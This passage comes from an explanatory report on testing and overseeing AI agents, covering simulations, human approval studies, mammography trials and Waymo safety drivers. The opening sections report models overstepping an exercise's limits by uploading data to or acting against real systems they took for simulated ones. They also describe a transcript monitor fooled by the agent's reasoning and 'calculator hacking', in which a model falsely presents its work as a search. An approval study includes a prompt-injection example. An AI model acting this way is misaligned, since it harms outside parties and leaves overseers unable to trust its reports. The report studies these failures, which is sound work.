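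The researchers then edited the evidence the model had just seen and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. With signs of a real network in the evidence, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs either way. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on stated beliefs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and 22 per cent of those runs still searched for a simulated way to do it.

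Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Further proof that the company was real only reduced its rate of action against the site from 69 to 67 per cent. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, mostly for reading data, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the company looked would have missed the effects of the banner and the note.

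An agent's mistaken belief that its actions are simulated can also mislead the system that checks them. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, which led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the harm only because that model had noticed it and written about it. A clinic could use two checkers, one that reads the agent's explanation and one that sees only the commands and their results.

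Anthropic found no single cause. Much of the models' training takes place in simulations, which may lead them to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds, correct in themselves, that a website was fake. The safest arrangement doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks its environment is real. The sandbox has no route to the outside, and the gate on the real records system blocks an unapproved deletion even if the agent is sure that the patients are imaginary.

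### Forecasts from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it more realistic. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release, and researchers can then check that forecast with the same grader. Because the prompts are real, they contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2's rates of test awareness in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

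This is the best evidence so far that a simulation can predict real rates of misconduct. Over three releases, the forecasts and the later rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misconduct are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would also do well. The direction of change is a more informative test. Across nine kinds of forbidden content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

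The researchers had preregistered a harder comparison, against the guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate than this guess in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A simulation is therefore worth running mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which nobody can be sure of beforehand.

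The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was

35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21 times higher.

Most of the error arose because the software that generated the replies differed from the software in use. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The same method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. However, Williams and colleagues established this after the release, and only for this one fairly common fault.

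There is less evidence about higher-order actions. The forecasts covered ordinary chat and left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent. Like a random audit, a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Outsiders also lack OpenAI's recent records. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, had an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on OpenAI's records.

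A clinic could copy the procedure on a small scale. Before changing models, it could run last month's merge requests through the new model in a sandbox, record the expected rate of bad merges, and compare this forecast with the real rate a month later. If the forecast is far off, the clinic should trust the next one less.

### Replaying whole tasks

An agent's task may involve hundreds of commands, and each result depends on the state of other systems. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying a recorded task with a new model that receives the stored results of the old model's commands. This needs few resources and doesn't affect real systems. But the stored results no longer apply if the new model issues a different command. The comparison also measures only whether the two models reach the same conclusions, so a fault they share would count as a success.

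Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it much more information: the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to live services. Another model, acting as judge, then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

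Both the imitator and the judge ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the imitator against that judge, so the simulated output could still have been wrong even though the judge rated it well. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own recorded coding tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in OpenAI's real internal use. That is encouraging for simulating agents, but predicting a model's behaviour from its own records is easier than predicting its successor's.

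Anthropic replayed its incidents with newer models, and the results depended heavily on the recording. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its upload, Claude Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23 per cent of replays. In the recording of the unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay also began after another model had already made bad decisions. This may matter a lot, since Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder about the limits of the exercise came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between.

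The researchers therefore also built new simulations in which a model starts from scratch on an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. There is no real-world rate to compare these figures with. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious, partly because none had combined realistic signs with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

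## Studies of how well people judge the actions put before them

When neither a sandbox nor past tests can show what an action will do, the clinic relies on its manager's judgement. Researchers have measured how often people in her position notice a wrong proposal, first in experiments with doctors reading scans and more recently with people supervising agents.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

People often accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other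 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large (r = 0.93 to 0.97, where the maximum is 1). But the experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the percentages to practice, because the AI was simulated.

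A later study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged a set of cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recognised) fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the tool. But in 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, they did better with it than without it, so they weren't following it blindly. In a clinic, a checker that flags suspicious actions may lead the manager to look less carefully at the actions it doesn't flag.

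Experience gives some protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated healthy scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did worse, so experience alone isn't a safeguard.

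Dratsch suggested remedies that include showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes *Radiology*. The experiment did not test either of these.

### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

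g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In the same researchers' experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the AI. Combinations also did better at creating content (g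 = 0.19) than at choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), although the gain for creating content could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which counts against the first of Dratsch's remedies.

Approving a deletion means choosing between fixed options, which is the less promising kind of task. The manager can still add a lot if she recognises harmful deletions better than the agent does. The averages may also understate the value of her veto, because they give refusing a harmless deletion the same weight as allowing a disastrous one.

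### Approving an agent's actions

An approval prompt usually shows only the agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

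Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The above, with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
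| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may also have reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People did equally badly with the last two screens on violations that depended on several earlier steps, approving 7 of 30 with each.

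Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, a much larger share than real agents usually produce. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then with the best screen they would block 7 or 8 of the 10, along with about 140 harmless requests. Reviewing all 1,000 would take around nine hours. In practice, a manager who saw so few harmful requests might become less suspicious and block fewer of both kinds.

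In a separate test, an automatic monitor that traced where each file's contents came from detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. For rules that software can track, such as "summary totals only", the clinic should probably not depend on a person.

People without technical backgrounds will also have to supervise agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven, taking about eight seconds per decision on average. Others saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer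 passed on to them, including all seven excessive ones. They blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful.

A third group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Excessive actions also aren't always harmful. One was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent of the group who approved each action separately allowed. That group still approved about a third of the other excessive actions.

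Involving people earlier may be more effective. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people using four forms of oversight. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to correct the remaining ones didn't improve to the same degree.

### Confidence, time and repetition

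A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect its automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

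Experienced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that more time would help. Dissanayake, Hossain and Yan all measured time, but none of them varied how much time people had, so their experiments don't show what a time limit would do.

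Obvious failures make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown participants their earlier results. Practice may explain part of this, but telling the manager which errors she missed takes so little effort that it is worth trying.

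Better displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the old display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), and they were more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85). People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

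Caution can protect people even when they don't notice a specific problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people either used websites with manipulative designs themselves or watched a recording of an agent using them. The text reports that supervision helped with 14 of 16 designs, but the paper's figures show improvement on 10, no change on 4 and worse results on 2. The supervisors reported noticing fewer manipulations than people working alone did, but they often avoided them anyway by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected.

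None of these experiments had people approve hundreds of requests, as a clinic's manager might. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending her more actions can make the system less safe. If an agent asks her 500 times a day instead of five, she may carelessly approve the request that matters. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, also offers the decline in attention only as a hypothesis to test. Such a decline would also affect programs that learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a program that predicts the manager's answers could learn to reproduce those she gave when tired.

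Approving actions is also a small part of supervision. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and identified seven activities: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing the result, giving corrections, fixing things by hand and updating the agent's standing instructions. While waiting, some supervised other agents and one watched YouTube. In a sample of developers' online discussions, Park and colleagues found 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring it in progress. People may just find reviewing more interesting to discuss. Reviewing finished work lets a developer reject bad code, but it is a poor fit for irreversible actions, such as deleting a patient's record at the clinic.

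### Judging first or confirming

All these supervisors saw the agent's proposal or finished work before they judged it. In the blind version of the agreement gate, the manager instead judges the two Moreau records without seeing the agent's recommendation, and the harness compares the manager's answer with the agent's.

Agreement is evidence only if the second judgement could easily have come out differently, and seeing the proposal makes the manager more likely to say yes. The Nottingham readings give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Readers working alone missed 29 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed, and with the AI they missed 61 per cent. If the same rates held for harmful deletions, a gate that compared separate answers would let through 29 per cent of the agent's mistakes, and one that asked for confirmation would let through 61 per cent.

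Judging first removes the agent's influence on the manager, but the same file may still mislead them both, as Jeanne's dormant record could.

The harness can also reveal the agent's answer by accident. If it sends the manager only the pairs that the agent wants to treat as duplicates, she will soon realise that the agent's answer is always "duplicate". The harness therefore has to mix in decoys, which are pairs that the agent would leave alone. At two minutes a pair, 200 proposed deletions and 200 decoys would take her about 13 hours a year. That is manageable, but 10,000 merges with as many decoys would take 667 hours. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, because two people asked to write a letter to a patient will almost never write the same one, even if both letters are fine.

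Fogliato and colleagues compared similar designs in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. For a gate, that would mean fewer missed harms but more false alarms. These radiologists also found the AI less useful, but took no longer over the task. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think harder, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, as a group, than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

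In both studies, people could change their first answer after seeing the AI's, which a gate should not allow. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that trainee radiologists revised their ratings sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. The clinic can let the manager reconsider, but the harness should record her first answer, and stop and bring in someone else if there is any disagreement.

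### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness may not be enough, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the automatic checks were limited and still missed most of the hidden defects.

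A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name on a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. EU or national law may waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

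The two people must check separately, but the Act doesn't require either of them to compare the faces before learning that the system has found a match. Their answers may be independent of each other without being independent of the machine. With the Nottingham figures as a stand-in, and assuming that the two people's errors are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both accept a given machine error is

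0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 37 per cent.

One person judging without seeing the machine's answer would make the same error 29 per cent of the time, so a single blind judgement could protect better than two confirmations. Two blind judgements would reduce this to about 8 per cent. Face matching may differ a lot from mammography, but the comparison shows why the order of steps matters as well as the number of people.

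As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, so anyone planning around a deadline should check the amended text in force.

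### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and let them blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts the system.

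Manheim and Homewood share part of this worry, noting that the AI Act assumes oversight is effective without giving evidence. But they think well-designed human review can work if its designers can show how. The experiments partly support them. With the best screen, Hossain's volunteers refused three-quarters of unsafe requests, and even Yan's untrained users blocked more than half of the excessive actions.

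Green's argument can hold even if review does some good. Suppose the clinic could buy an agent that makes 2 harmful proposals in every 1,000, or a cheaper one that makes 10. It chooses the cheaper one because the manager will review every proposal. If she lets through 24.2 per cent of the harmful ones, as Hossain's volunteers did with the best screen, 2.4 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals take effect, compared with 2 if the clinic had bought the better agent and used no review.

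## Field evidence from medicine and driving

Experiments on reviewers last an hour or two, and missed errors hurt nobody. Hospitals and car companies have deployed AI systems in stages for years and recorded what happened to patients and road users. Their records are good evidence on whether a staged system does better than people working without it, but much weaker evidence on whether the staging is the reason.

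### A silent trial of a kidney model

A hospital usually tests a new model on old records first, and then in a silent trial on current patients, whose doctors don't see its predictions. The hospital finds out later which predictions were right. *Artificial intelligence in context* adds that a silent trial can help a hospital choose risk thresholds and check whether the system fits into the staff's work.

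*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases resolve on their own, while others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors often follow these children for years with repeated scans and sometimes painful tests. A model that recognised the obstructed kidneys early might spare the other children some of these tests.

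The team trained the model on 1,643 kidney images from 294 patients. On images held back from the same collection, it had an AUROC of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect score. It recognised 92 per cent of the obstructed kidneys and correctly classified 69 per cent of the others as unobstructed.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 images from new patients while the doctors worked as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, so it missed none of the 136 obstructed kidneys but raised false alarms on the other 387. A hospital that tracked only missed obstructions would have found no errors.

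Kwong and colleagues considered three explanations: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the new images looked different even after the same cropping and brightness adjustments. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51, and neutralising either factor got it no higher than 0.57.

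The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the processed new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns, so the model had probably come to depend on features of the files that were unrelated to kidneys. More testing on the original collection could not have exposed this, because every file in it was a JPEG.

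The researchers had used the first trial's data to choose the repair, so that trial could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 new images. The AUROC was now 0.91. The model detected 97 per cent of the 75 obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54 per cent of the others, giving about 73 correct warnings and 290 false ones. That many false warnings could be acceptable when selecting patients for a closer look, but not for surgery.

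Kwong and colleagues classed a case as "obstructed" if surgeons had eventually operated, so the trial measured agreement with the surgeons. A prediction of obstruction would have counted as correct even if the operation was unnecessary. The researchers also counted repeated scans of one child as separate cases, which makes the sample look larger than it was.

A clinic could do the same with its records agent by letting it propose merges for a month while the staff worked without seeing the proposals. The clinic might discover that the live system writes dates of birth in a different order from the exported records used in testing.

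In breast screening, Google ran its mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new data differed enough from the old to require a new threshold. The software had done well on 115,973 earlier mammograms, but that large retrospective test had not been enough to set the threshold for live use.

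Many silent trials are less informative. A 2026 review in *Nature Health*, led from Adelaide University, examined silent trials worldwide and found huge variation in how researchers conducted them and what they measured. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, says that some trials reported measures of the AI that were of no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the AI performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both this review and the kidney study, would like the trials to become mandatory.

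Evidence from later stages is also limited. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development and included only 18. Few monitored a system in live use, and radiology was overrepresented. Live evidence matters because a silent trial can't show what doctors do with the predictions. A model that passes a silent trial may still lead doctors to repeat its mistakes, as wrong suggestions did in the mammography experiments.

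### Software that questions a radiologist

European breast screening relied on agreement between radiologists before AI was introduced. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and in Germany a woman is cleared at once only if both consider it normal. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the addition of AI software to this process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologist read the mammogram first, and the software served as a check on her reading. If she called the mammogram normal but the software flagged it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the worrying area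 and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the suggestion.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software classified 3,959 scans as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of these cases, a radiologist had called the scan normal and then saw the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. One in 11 alerts therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. These diagnoses made up about an eighth of all the cancers found in the group, and radiologists had to take a second look at fewer than 1 per cent of scans. When Eisemann and colleagues published the results, they did not know how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts, but they planned to find out through two to three years of follow-up.

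A second feature of the software tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The gap may be due to chance or differences between readers, but it would also be expected if the "normal" tag made people look less carefully.

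The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates hardly differed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters a great deal, because nobody assigned women to the groups at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis. They estimated the probability e that a given scan would be read with AI, based on the pair of readers and the tag, and weighted the scans as follows:

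weight in the AI group = 1 − e

weight in the control group = e

The weights count scans most heavily if they could easily have ended up in either group. Without the weights, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other, an increase of only 8 per cent, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The correction is sensible because the AI group had received more of the easy scans, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. A check with a placebo in place of the AI gave an effect of 0.8 per cent, with an interval from −9.9 to 11.6, so a bias of several points could remain. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the researchers.

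### Software that decides how many people look

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. This kind of gate reduces the amount of human reading while still requiring a person's judgement on every scan.

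*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared screening with and without AI support in groups of almost equal size. Screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and the detection rate was 29 per cent higher with AI (confidence interval 9 to 51). Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a reduction of 44 per cent.

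| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Randomised | No | Yes |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Human readers per scan with AI | Two | One or two |

Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers would otherwise have done harm. Both studies found more cancers in situ, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. In PRAIM, these made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and in MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers. A better measure of missed harm is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

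*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the two-year follow-up of the MASAI trial. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of showing that the interval cancer rate was at most 20 per cent higher with AI support. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or a moderate increase.

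Sensitivity rose more clearly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent (p = 0.031). It is calculated as

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 262/355 without AI and 338/420 with it. The totals differ by 65, although randomisation should have made the two groups alike. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening but reduced interval cancers by only 11. Most of the others were probably either cancers that the control group's next screening will find or ones that would never have caused trouble. Any of the latter raise the sensitivity without helping anyone. Later screening rounds should show how many there were.

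The workload figure is probably the most useful result for designing gates. Halving the human checks need not increase missed harms if a good risk score decides which checks to drop. But Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still has to read each scan. The readers were also moderately to highly experienced, and all the sites used the same AI system and type of mammography machine.

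Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found an average AUROC of 0.89. But they predicted anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 for a new screening programme, so a hospital can't rely on the average and has to test the system locally. They give the most weight to MASAI, a randomised trial, because confounding could have produced the gains in non-randomised studies.

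### What the safety drivers prevented

A self-driving car can't wait for two people to discuss each turn, so its developers deploy the whole system in stages. They test it in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public roads with a trained person behind the wheel, then offer driverless rides in a limited area and expand from there. Waymo, the Google sister company that operates driverless taxis, began road tests in 2009 and made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. By early 2020 it was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, of which 5 to 10 per cent were driverless. The cars kept to roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, and Waymo suspended driverless service in heavy rain and dust storms.

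The stages also check one another. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that engineers brake hard on a closed course to confirm that the simulated car brakes like the real one. Waymo did not consider either simulation or real driving enough on its own to decide that a system was ready.

A safety driver agrees to the software's actions by not intervening, and she has only seconds to object. Her interventions make it harder for the company to judge the software's safety, because she may be the reason a drive ended without a crash. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated what would have happened if she had not intervened.

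The researchers started with the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment the driver took over, then ran the software version the car had been using to find the path it would have taken. If that path crossed the recorded path of another road user, they ran a further simulation, because the other person might have reacted. For example, suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian who was only standing near a crossing, and the safety driver took over to keep up speed. The car behind didn't brake in the recording because it had no need to, so it would appear to hit the Waymo car if its recorded path were replayed with the Waymo car slowing. The researchers therefore replaced that recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve after a typical reaction time. If the two vehicles still touched, they classed the contact by the likely injury.

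In 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020, there were 18 real contacts, and simulations predicted 29 more if the safety drivers had not taken over. Without those takeovers, there would have been about two and a half times as many contacts. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers prevented no contact, though few takeovers were related to safety. None of the 47 contacts would have been expected to cause severe injuries, but eight involved a real or predicted airbag deployment, five of them in simulation.

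The safety drivers' success depended on the type of collision:

| Type of contact | Happened | Prevented, according to simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions at an angle, as at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipes in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Rear-end collisions | 14 | 2 |
| All others | 2 | 4 |

In all 14 real rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A person in the front seat can do little about this. A single figure for the harm a supervisor prevents would have hidden the difference between these collisions and those a supervisor can do more about.

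The simulated column is less certain than the real one. Waymo's model of human reactions is proprietary and gives one fixed response to each situation. Real reaction times vary, and a fraction of a second can decide whether two cars touch. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The simulations are more believable than most because they start from real events and cover only a few seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up.

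### Crash rates without a driver

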